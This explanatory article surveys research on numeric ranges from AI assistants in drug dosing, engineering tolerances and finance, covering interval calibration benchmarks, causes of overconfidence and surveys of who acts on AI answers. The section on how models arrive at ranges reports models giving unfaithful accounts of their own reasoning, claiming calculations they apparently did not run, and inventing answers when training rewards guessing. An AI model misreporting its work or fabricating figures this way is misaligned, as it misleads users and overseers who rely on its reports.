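# Numeric ranges from AI assistants in drug dosing, engineering tolerances and finance

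## What a numeric range can mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write their answers piece by piece. People ask them how much of a drug to take, how closely a shaft should fit its hole, or what a stock might return next year. The assistant often answers with a model-supplied range, meaning a lower and an upper number. Researchers have tested such ranges heavily in medicine, less in finance and very little in engineering.

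Suppose a user asks "What should my potassium be?" and the assistant replies "3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L" without explaining what the range means. It could be the range a laboratory finds in most healthy adults, the limits a doctor wants a particular patient to stay within, such as someone on heart medication, or, less plausibly, a guess at the user's next blood test. If the test comes back at 5.2, the user may have nothing to worry about under the first interpretation, may need to call the doctor under the second, and may only have learned that the guess was wrong under the third.

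### Three kinds of range

An estimate interval is a range that should contain one unknown true value, which exists already or will exist later. The range can miss that value. For example, a steel block has a true length, but nobody can observe it directly. A machinist can only infer it from a measurement, such as a micrometer reading, so an honest report gives an interval.

A rule or specification sets the limits of a permitted range, and a value must stay inside them. In an example from OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a grocery scale with a standard 1 kg weight on it must show between 999.5 g and 1,000.5 g. The guide, from the intergovernmental body that harmonises national rules on measuring instruments, treats the choice of such limits as a business or policy decision. Checking this range means confirming that those are the limits in the rule and that the rule covers this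 scale. It makes no sense to ask whether the range "contains the truth", because someone set the limits rather than discovering them.

A reference range covers the test results of most healthy people in a population that the laboratory specifies. It is usually the middle 95% of results from a well-defined healthy group (Timbrell, 2024, *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*). One healthy person in 20 therefore falls outside it on any given test. On ten independent tests, a healthy person has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of falling inside every range. Timbrell objects to the older name, "normal range", because patients can read "normal" as "healthy" and be alarmed by a result just outside it.

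| | Medicine | Engineering | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate interval | Days until a patient goes home after a hip operation | True length of a steel block, given a micrometer reading | Next year's return on a stock |
| Permitted range | Doses that a drug's label allows | Diameters that a drawing allows for a shaft | Share of a pension fund that its rules let managers hold in stocks |
| Reference range | Potassium levels of most healthy adults at one laboratory | No exact counterpart; the spread of strengths across a batch of bolts comes closest | No exact counterpart; the usual price-to-earnings ratios in an industry come closest |

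The kinds of range are easy to confuse because professions name them inconsistently. An inspector uses "tolerance interval" for a permitted range, while a statistician uses it for an interval built from a sample to contain at least a stated share of a population, with a stated confidence. ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data* uses the statistical sense. Estimate intervals also have several names. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, calls an interval obtained from a measurement a "coverage interval" and advises against "confidence interval", which has a separate meaning in statistics. Papers on language models mostly ignore this advice. A model's training text presumably includes all of these usages.

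A decision often involves both a range of acceptable values and a range of uncertainty about the actual value. Say a drawing allows a shaft between 24.98 and 25.00 mm, and a measurement puts the shaft between 24.994 and 25.002 mm. The machinist can see that the shaft may or may not be acceptable. If an assistant narrows the measurement's range to 24.997 to 24.999 mm without good reason, the shaft will pass even though it may be too large.

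### What "too narrow" means for each

An estimate interval is too narrow when it understates the uncertainty, and the remedy is to widen it. For example, an assistant that puts next year's return on a volatile stock at 6% to 8% has left out the real possibility of a loss. Psychologists call the habit of giving such intervals overprecision, which *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) defines as "unwarranted certainty in the accuracy of one's knowledge or beliefs".

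Machining tolerances are different. Suppose an assistant recommends 24.99 to 25.00 mm for the same drawing, which is half the band the drawing allows. Every shaft that meets the tighter limits also meets the drawing's, so no bad part gets through, but the shop pays for slower machining and scraps shafts that would have worked. Manufacturers sometimes accept this cost on purpose. OIML's guide describes acceptance limits set inside the tolerance limits, with a "guard band" between them, to allow for measurement error. It calls the chance of rejecting a good item the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Tightening the limits lowers the consumer's risk and raises the producer's. This only works if the tighter range lies inside the correct one. Limits for a press fit, for example, are wrong for a part that has to slide, however tight they are.

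The conditions attached to a range matter most with doses. For example, a drug's label might allow 8 to 10 mg for most adults and 2 to 4 mg for people with failing kidneys. An assistant that answers "8 to 10 mg" to someone with failing kidneys has given a range of the right width but with the wrong values. Widening it to "2 to 10 mg" includes every correct dose but still permits an overdose. Widening a range can improve a forecast, but it doesn't correct a dose limit and may do harm. Some research on model intervals therefore has limited application to doses. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), for example, uses conformal prediction, a method that uses past misses to set how far to adjust an interval, which is sensible for an estimate but wrong for a limit on a label.

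A reference range that is correct for the people it came from can be wrong for the reader. The best-documented example is the count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. People with the Duffy-null blood type, which is common in populations of African descent, have lower counts without being ill. *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts* (Barouqa, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2026) reports a reference range of 1.01 to 4.34 thousand cells per microlitre, based on the records of 122 healthy Duffy-null adults at a hospital in Alabama. The laboratory's general range was 1.80 to 7.30. Three-quarters of the group had counts of 1.76 or less, so most of them would have looked abnormal by the general range.

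The share of people misclassified depends on the local limits as well as on the people tested. Barouqa and colleagues cite a four-country study in which institutional ranges misclassified 21.7% of Duffy-null participants in the United States and 50.9% in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi participants came from Jazan province, where the institutional lower limit is 2.5 thousand, according to *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia* (Madkhali, 2026). Misclassification can lead to a bone marrow biopsy. *Frequency of benign neutropenia among Black versus White individuals* found that Black patients more often had these biopsies for modestly low counts, at about $6,000 each at the hospital studied. Lowering the limit for everyone would not solve the problem, because it would miss real deficiencies in other people.

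A reference range can depend on sex as well as ancestry. Among 1,175 Ethiopian blood donors, the upper limit for the liver enzyme ALT was about 43 units per litre in men and 37 in women, according to *Reference intervals of routine clinical chemistry parameters among apparently healthy young adults*. A result of 40 would therefore be within the range for men but above the range for women. An assistant that doesn't know the reader's sex or the laboratory can't tell which range applies.

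### Nominal level, coverage, width and calibration

Estimate intervals are the only numeric ranges that can be scored against the truth. Suppose someone asks an assistant 100 questions and requests a 90% interval for each. The nominal level, which is the share of intervals that should contain the true value, is 90%. If only 70 of the intervals turn out to contain it, the coverage is 70%. Calibration is the agreement between nominal level and coverage, and here it is poor, with a gap of 20 percentage points. The intervals missed 30 times, three times as often as a user who trusted the 90% label would have expected.

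Chance alone can't plausibly explain a gap that large. If each interval had an independent 90% chance of containing the truth, the count would land between 84 and 96 about 19 times in 20. Chance has a larger effect in small batches. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, scored only seven 95% intervals per run on one of its two exams, so a single miss would lower coverage from 100% to 86%.

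An interval's width is its upper number minus its lower. Scoring has to include width because coverage alone is easy to game. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity is useless, yet it never misses, as Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench*. A good set of intervals reaches its nominal coverage level while staying as narrow as the forecaster's knowledge allows.

Coverage is measured over many intervals. A user who asks one question gets one interval, which either contains the true value or doesn't, and the user can't tell which from the interval alone. The best the user can do is look at the assistant's record on similar questions. Even for the best of the eleven models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested, the intervals contained the true value only 79.1% of the time, against a target of 90%.

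Many answers give a range without a nominal confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, it gave about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area, with a "plausible range" of roughly 4.52 to 4.96 million. The low end followed a projected decline, and the high end assumed that the recent trend would continue. It is reasonable to build a range from two scenarios, but doing so doesn't give the range a probability. If the true figure turns out to be 5.0 million, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or whether this was the one time in ten (or one in three) that the range was expected to miss. Even a stated level may have little to do with the range it accompanies. Bahaj and colleagues found no correlation between the confidence level they asked for and the width of the intervals they got.

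The 95% in a reference range is the share of people in the reference group whose results fall inside the range. It is easy to misread as a nominal level. A result inside the range does not mean that a person is 95% likely to be healthy.

### Four ways a model can arrive at a range

A language model can recall a range from its training text, compute one, copy one from a page it has just retrieved, or make one up. How much to trust the range depends a good deal on which of these happened.

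Models recall best what their training text repeats often. A model can reproduce the usual dose of a common painkiller because it appears on thousands of pages, though the figure may come from an old label or another country's. Recall is less reliable for rare facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The clearance for an obscure fitting is probably more like a birthday than like the painkiller dose.

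An assistant can compute a range, for example by multiplying a per-kilogram dose by a child's weight. Models can do arithmetic internally. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, however, the model described carrying the one. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of. Their method captures only part of the model's internal activity, so they may have missed the calculation. Even so, an assistant's claim that it calculated a range is weak evidence that it did. A log showing that it ran a calculator or code is much better evidence.

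Researchers call made-up values numerical hallucination, a loose term that, according to *Benford's Curse* (2025), also covers miscounts and wrongly copied numbers. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They blame the way developers train and grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism in Claude that is consistent with this. Claude declines to answer by default, but recognising a name switches that default off. When it recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, it invents an answer. The same could happen with a drug whose name the model recognises but whose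 dose it never learned, though the researchers did not test that.

"8 to 10 mg" looks the same on the screen whether the model just read it in a source or made it up. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with retrieved pages. If a model was trained on a document, it can write an answer that seems to come from the page but comes entirely from memory. The paper tested ways to detect whether nine models had seen a given document in training. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored 0.55 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's internal activity with and without the document scored 0.71 to 0.95. Ordinary users can't make that comparison, and even this better method shows only that the model had probably seen the document, not whether it relied on memory for this answer.

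Asking the assistant where its numbers came from may help a little. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested four small and mid-sized open models by giving them one-sentence documents and simple factual questions, then asking where their answers came from. In most setups, both the answer and the stated source were as expected in at least 92% of runs. Swapping or deleting the document after the model had answered never changed the stated source, but transplanting the internal state left over from answering a question with a different document did. The stated source therefore draws on a real trace of the earlier processing. However, the questions covered facts like capital cities, and the paper does not claim that such reports are accurate in general, so it gives no good reason to rely on them for a dose.

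A link lets the reader check whether the two numbers are on the page and which patients, parts or years they apply to. This works even if the model never used the page.

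## How often the stated intervals contain the truth

Users can check a published number by following a link to its source, but for a rough estimate or a forecast they may have only the interval. Researchers have tested such intervals on hundreds of questions at a time. In every study, intervals stated with 90% confidence or more contained the truth less often than they should have. About 80% of the intervals contained it in the better tests, and about 6% in the worst.

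### Estimates of existing facts

FermiEval, the benchmark in *LLMs are Overconfident*, uses 500 test questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. The questions ask for orders of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover the state of Pennsylvania (about 10^13). Small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave intervals at several confidence levels, with a whole power of ten at each end. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time, missing about 175 of the 500 questions instead of the roughly 5 expected from a well-calibrated forecaster.

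Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often its intervals contained the correct answer. They did so 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals.

Two features of the test probably lower these figures a little. The answer key gives a single power of ten, which often depends on the question writer's assumptions. The prompt also called for a zero-width interval when a model was sure enough of one power, and such an interval misses if the key is off by even one power. Debatable keys could explain a few points of the 34-point shortfall, but hardly all of it.

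Bahaj and colleagues asked two older OpenAI models nearly 7,000 questions with numeric answers, drawn from collections on company finance, medicine and general knowledge. GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals contained 21% of the finance answers, 60% of the medical ones and 67% of the general ones. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures were 6%, 48% and 59%. The finance results may be low partly because those questions come from individual companies' reports, and the prompt template has no place for the report. Still, a model that hasn't seen a figure should give a very wide interval, and most of the finance intervals were not that wide.

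The width of these intervals didn't follow the requested confidence level, so the same model's intervals could be too narrow for one request and too wide for another. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4o-mini gave intervals that covered about 80% of the general-knowledge answers, whether the prompt asked for 95% or 60%. When Bahaj and colleagues showed the model three of its own intervals for each question and asked it to propose a better one, coverage of the medical answers fell from 60% to 51%.

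Newer models can do even worse on obscure statistics. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, about 400 population figures, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives and the percentage of people from Germany who are "extremely high" in conscientiousness. The 95% intervals contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. Some of the questions are vague, since "extremely high" has no standard cut-off, but a careful forecaster would widen the interval to allow for that.

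Many of these intervals were also centered too far from the true value. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median guess was 18%, while the true median was 40%. In a small trial, web search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. Only GPT-5.2 appeared to improve, and that could have been chance.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models for a probability distribution over each of 178 statistics on pay, company funding and health, then compared the models' estimates with estimates made from a few real cases drawn from the data. A model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on five cases, such as the weights of five patients, though this varied by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a five-case sample on 74% of the health statistics but on only 37% of the pay statistics. Accuracy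 and confidence were only weakly related, so a narrow interval from these models is poor evidence that the estimate is accurate.

### Forecasts

Qin and Andriushchenko used 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, about a quarter of them on business, finance and technology. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. One question was about the 2025 shortfall in the silver supply, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. In the main test, the eleven models could search about 320,000 articles from earlier in 2025 before giving a 90% interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the true answer most often, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2's intervals contained it only 61.5% of the time.

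Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true answer, fell as the answers got larger. It was above 80% for most models when answers were between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most models, and below 50% for several, when answers were above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to a poor sense of scale, although large quantities may also be harder to forecast.

It also fell with each round of searching, from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times. Models tend to keep searching when they can't find the answer, so the drop probably reflects harder questions rather than harm from the extra searches. A user who sees that an assistant searched many times before giving a range has some reason to trust the range less.

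More reasoning helped some models. In a version of the test that supplied background text instead of a search tool, Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 65% of the time at low reasoning effort and 73% at high effort. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from higher effort, which widened intervals without significantly raising coverage. The difference may be due to the questions, since a model can reason from background text but can't work out a survey result it never learned. The kind of question seems to matter at least as much as the model. Opus 4.5 did far worse on the population figures than on the forecasts, even though the population test asked for 95% intervals, which should be wider.

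Most users probably don't ask for a confidence level, and intervals given without one contain the truth less often. When Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90% confidence level from the prompt, coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike the older models that Bahaj and colleagues tested, the newer models widen their intervals when the prompt asks for more confidence, but not by enough, and the gap between the requested level and actual coverage grows as the requested level rises.

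### Charging for width and for misses

Coverage treats a near miss and a wild one alike. The interval score charges for the size of a miss as well as for the interval's width. For an interval from *l* to *u* with a nominal level of 1 − α, the formula is:

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the nearer end, if the true value lies outside)

Lower scores are better. At the 90% level α is 0.1, so each unit by which an interval misses the true value adds 20 to its score. Suppose the true value is 75. The interval 40 to 60 has a width of 20 and misses by 15, so it scores 20 + 20 × 15 = 320. The interval 20 to 80 contains the true value, so it scores only its width, 60. If the true value were 55, both intervals would contain it and the narrower one would score better, with 20 against 60. The penalty grows with the confidence claimed. At the 99% level each unit adds 200,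 so 40 to 60 would score 3,020 if the true value were 75.

Statisticians call this a proper score because forecasters get the best result on average by giving the interval they actually believe. Widening the interval increases the penalty for width, and narrowing it increases the expected penalty for misses.

Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms before scoring, so that forecasts in the billions don't outweigh those in single digits. GPT-5.1 scored clearly better than GPT-5.4 on this measure, although their intervals contained the outcome almost equally often (74.6% and 75.3% of the time). Sonnet 4.5's intervals missed about a third of the outcomes even though they were wide.

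### How much too narrow

Coverage also gives a rough estimate of how far a model understates its uncertainty, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution and that the intervals are centred correctly on average. A 90% interval should extend 1.645 standard deviations to each side. If it contains the truth only 70% of the time, it extends only 1.036 standard deviations, so the true spread is about 1.6 times what the interval implies (1.645 / 1.036). For a 99% interval with 65% coverage, the factor is about 2.8 (2.576 / 0.935).

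Widening a 90% interval of 40 to 60 by a factor of 1.6 gives about 34 to 66. The effect on extreme outcomes is much larger. An outcome expected once in 1,000 cases under the stated interval would happen about once in 25.

| Test | Nominal level | Coverage | Spread understated by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 |
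| Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, general knowledge | 95% | 67% | 2.0 |
| Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 95% | 60% | 2.3 |
| *LLMs are Overconfident*, average of models | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Hobor and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 42.6% | 3.5 |
| Hobor and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 9.5% | 16 |

The factors for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the least reliable, because the models' guesses about health statistics were too low on average. A factor of 16 mostly means that the estimate was wrong, since an interval around a bad estimate has to be very wide to contain the true value.

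### Hard questions and easy ones

Another way to test confidence is to ask a model how likely its answer is to be right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked this of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists have known since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect.

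In one of their tests, LifeEval, models give something close to an interval. Given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, the model guesses the age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the real probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. The models were overconfident at a margin of one year, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%, and underconfident at 20 years, where their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

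This effect doesn't need a psychological explanation. If stated confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it stays near the middle while accuracy varies, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Models that reason before answering followed difficulty much better on LifeEval. Their average confidence was 53.5%, against a real probability of 54.2%. The figures were 66.5% and 52.8% for ordinary chat models, and 79.8% and 53.0% for the small Claude Haiku 3. The life tables are public, so some of the models may have learned them in training, which would make LifeEval easier than a typical estimation task.

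The hard-easy effect also means that assistants probably do better in everyday use than the coverage figures suggest, because benchmark designers choose questions that models can't easily look up. Danny Oppenheimer, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar point in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. He says that an assistant asked for the population of London will search the web and be both right and rightly confident. However, a number that is this easy to find doesn't need an interval.

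### Possible causes

Nobody has established why the intervals come out too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* suggests that a model has a reasonable spread of possible answers but uses only part of it in any one attempt and leaves out the tails. If that part holds a share β of the total probability, a 90% interval taken from it covers 0.90β and a 99% interval covers 0.99β, so coverage can't exceed β at any requested level.

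This would explain why coverage stays flat as the requested level rises, but it fits the data only loosely. GPT-4o-mini's 64% coverage at the 99% level implies a β of about 0.65. With that β, coverage should be about 58% at the 90% level and 61% at the 95% level, but the observed figures were 63% and 59%. With 500 questions, chance alone moves each figure by a couple of points. The assumption that GPT-4o-mini ignores the requested level would fit the data about as well.

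The theory also implies that each attempt uses a different slice of the full spread, so combining many attempts should recover all of it. *LLMs are Overconfident* proves this mathematically under its assumptions, but the researchers didn't run the experiment because of its cost. Bahaj and colleagues ran a similar one. Taking the lowest and highest ends from three attempts raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage on finance questions from 18% to 34%. This fits the theory, but almost any theory would predict higher coverage because taking the outermost ends widens the interval.

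FermiEval itself provides better evidence that the model's probabilities are more spread out than its stated intervals. It built intervals from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to possible answers, which raised coverage at the 99% level from 64% to 90%. This supports the idea that the model neglects the tails, but it doesn't confirm the slice mechanism, which the paper presents as a hypothesis.

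There is more direct experimental evidence that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, causes overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, studied six open-weight models and found that this training harms calibration and that the chat format harms it further. The models' confidence in an answer was up to 26% higher when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. Michael and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the training harms calibration because people who rate answers during it may prefer confident ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test intervals, so it is plausible but unproven that the same overconfidence makes ranges too narrow.

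Models may also learn from human writing to give intervals that are too narrow, since people do this too. The evidence is mostly that models and people state confidence in similar ways. On LifeEval, chat models gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of answers, and people round theirs in much the same way. Both also show the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, but this would appear in anything whose stated confidence only loosely tracks difficulty.

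Chatbots also differ from people in ways that imitation doesn't explain. Bittel describes a study led by Trent Cash in which people and four chatbots predicted their scores on tasks such as trivia and recognising sketches, then estimated their scores afterwards. People who had predicted too high a score lowered their estimates, but the chatbots generally did not. Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. People also tend to give better intervals after seeing other people's answers, as Bahaj and colleagues point out, but GPT-4o-mini's intervals got worse when it reviewed a set of earlier answers.

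### Newer models

Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors, though some of the gains were tiny. GPT-5.4's lead of 0.7 points over GPT-5.1 could easily be due to chance with 1,000 questions.

The improvement is easier to see in stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The gap fell from 19.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 8.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 12.4 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 6.9 for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.5, released between those two, had a gap of 14.1 points, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest gap of all, at 34.4.

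Forecasting benchmarks, as Qin and Andriushchenko note, mostly use yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and good calibration on those may not carry over to numeric answers. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions about future science, but every model in the study was overconfident when predicting dates, a task much closer to giving a numeric estimate.

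The most recent interval results come from *CausalDS*. It gives AI agents a data table and a story about causes and effects, and the agents write code to estimate quantities such as the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. One measure combines errors in the estimates with interval scores, and lower is better. On the harder of its two exams, this measure fell from 3.17 for GPT-5.5 to 1.48 for GPT-6 Astra, and from 2.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 1.22 for Claude Fable 5.1.

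The 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time on both exams, and every model did worst on intervals. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate (90.4%) on the hard exam's yes-or-no and similar questions, but finished fourth overall because of its intervals.

Running code therefore doesn't guarantee an interval of the right width, though it guards against made-up numbers. In about three-quarters of the misses in *CausalDS*, the interval had the right centre but was too narrow. Other misses came from the choice of method. In one task the true effect was 0.42, and reasonable-looking ways of adjusting for a hidden factor gave anything from 0.11 to 0.82. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on three separate runs. An interval calculated with a single method allows for noise in the data but not for the chance that another method would give a very different answer.

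## Who acts on these ranges and how they read them

A range that excludes the true value does harm only if someone acts on it. In the United States, about a third of adults ask AI assistants about health, and a smaller share ask about money. Far fewer change a dose or buy a stock mainly because of the answer. Most surveys cover advice in general, so the number who act on a numeric range must be lower still.

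### Patients

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). The company took this figure from its own message data, which doesn't record what people do after asking. The figure probably includes questions with little medical content, such as how to compare insurance plans.

About a third of American adults ask AI about health, according to independent polls. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had asked AI for health information or advice in the past year. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report 34% from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June. OpenAI's survey found a much higher share, three in five adults in the past three months, and its wording or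 sample may explain the difference. In a later poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults ask AI about health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

In the Pew survey, one adult in five used chatbots to understand lab results, which often involve reference ranges. Many of them have nobody else to ask at the time. Among the AI users in KFF's first poll, 28% said a major reason for using AI was that their test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a provider.

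Fewer people act on a chatbot's answer than ask for one. Rock Health, which invests in and advises digital health companies, surveyed 8,000 US adults in December 2025 and described the results in *The tortoise and the hare of care*. Of the 32% who had asked a chatbot about health, 18% had adjusted a medication afterwards, or about 6% of all adults surveyed. Some of them may have done so on a doctor's advice, since 40% of the chatbot users had consulted a doctor, nurse or other professional, and people could report several actions.

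The survey most relevant to dosing is from SingleCare, a prescription discount company, which questioned 1,000 US adults in March 2026. Among those who had asked AI about medicines, 44% had looked up side effects or dosage. Among those who had used AI to guide how they took a medicine, 20% had changed the dosage. These percentages are rough at best because SingleCare's figures are inconsistent. It reports that 49% changed how they took a medicine, but only one of its seven age groups was above 49%, and everyone over 35 was in a group at 38% or lower. The overall and age-group percentages must refer to different sets of people.

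A doctor or pharmacist could catch a wrong number, but only if the patient talks to one. In KFF's first poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about physical health later saw a provider. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 14% of recent users skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. Their Gallup and West Health survey covered more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the information, and about a third distrusted it. Some people evidently act on advice they don't fully trust, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes may not stop them.

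Abdelwahed, Abd El-Nasser and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 21 Arab countries in 2024 for *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance*. Of the 9,337 who had heard of AI chatbots, 26.4% had used them for health. More than half of these users (54.5%) had asked about self-medication, which the questionnaire defined as taking medicines without consulting a doctor. The researchers recruited through social media, and the typical respondent was a 24-year-old with a university education, so the figures don't describe the region as a whole.

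### Clinicians

Surveys of clinicians mostly count any use of AI, including paperwork. OpenAI's report cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66% of physicians used AI for at least one task in 2024. Only 12% used it to help with a diagnosis, while 21% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. In another survey the report cites, 46% of nurses and 41% of pharmacists used generative AI at work every week, but those figures don't separate questions about doses from tasks such as rewording an email.

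ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organisation, reports in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* that clinicians use general chatbots for clinical questions. It put misuse of these chatbots first on its list for 2026. It points out that nobody has validated them for healthcare and that regulators don't treat them as medical devices.

### Investors

Investors use AI widely for research but say it is seldom the main influence on their decisions. HSBC's *The Trust Threshold* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,993 people in ten markets, all with at least $100,000 to invest. Of these, 73% used AI for help with finance and investment, 32% named it as a source of their latest investment idea, and 12% called it the most influential factor in their latest decision. Among American respondents, 57% used AI and 7% called it the most influential factor. Although HSBC sells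 the human advice that came out ahead, and people may not know what influenced them most, the gap between consulting AI and acting on it is large.

In other surveys, more people reported acting on AI financial advice. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Motley Fool survey in which 35% of respondents used language models to make the final decision on whether to buy or sell a stock. The survey included only people who already used generative AI, which raises the figure. Credit One Bank, an American card issuer, reports that 26% of consumers had used AI for financial advice and that 20% had made a significant financial decision based mainly on it. If both percentages refer to all consumers, at least three in four of those who had used AI for financial advice also acted on it, which is hard to reconcile with HSBC's results.

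Ordinary Americans are less likely even to ask AI for financial guidance. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports from a 2026 Gallup survey that three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year, and that 18% of those, or about 14% of all adults, had used AI. Only 3% of adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. YouGov also found 14% among 854 people who invest without an adviser.

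All these figures are self-reported. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, instead measured behaviour, using 21 ChatGPT outages during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. The study compared trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading in the same stocks at the same times of day over the previous five trading days. During outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. Some of these investors were evidently using ChatGPT when they traded. The data contain no prompts, so nobody can tell how many wanted a forecast range and how many wanted a news summary.

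Measures of disagreement about individual stocks also rose during the outages, which suggests that ChatGPT gives its users similar views. If thousands of investors hold the same range and it is too narrow, their errors will not cancel out the way errors in independent guesses would.

### Engineers and machinists

For engineers and machinists, the useful figure would be the share who have cut a part or chosen a material using an assistant's numbers without checking them against the drawing or the standard. As with pharmacists, a count of those who use AI at work doesn't measure this. Surveys of patients and investors can't be used instead, because a workshop usually measures a part before using it. That inspection will catch a shaft that doesn't match its drawing, but not a wrong tolerance in the drawing itself.

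### How people read ranges and stated confidence

*Graininess of judgment under uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes how people trade accuracy for informativeness, often preferring a narrow estimate to a wide one that is more likely to be right. An investor might hear from one source that a stock will return 6% to 8% next year, and from another that it will return between a 30% loss and a 45% gain. The second range better reflects the uncertainty, but the first seems more useful and sounds more expert. An assistant that gives narrow ranges therefore gives people what they like, and they may not complain until a result falls outside the range.

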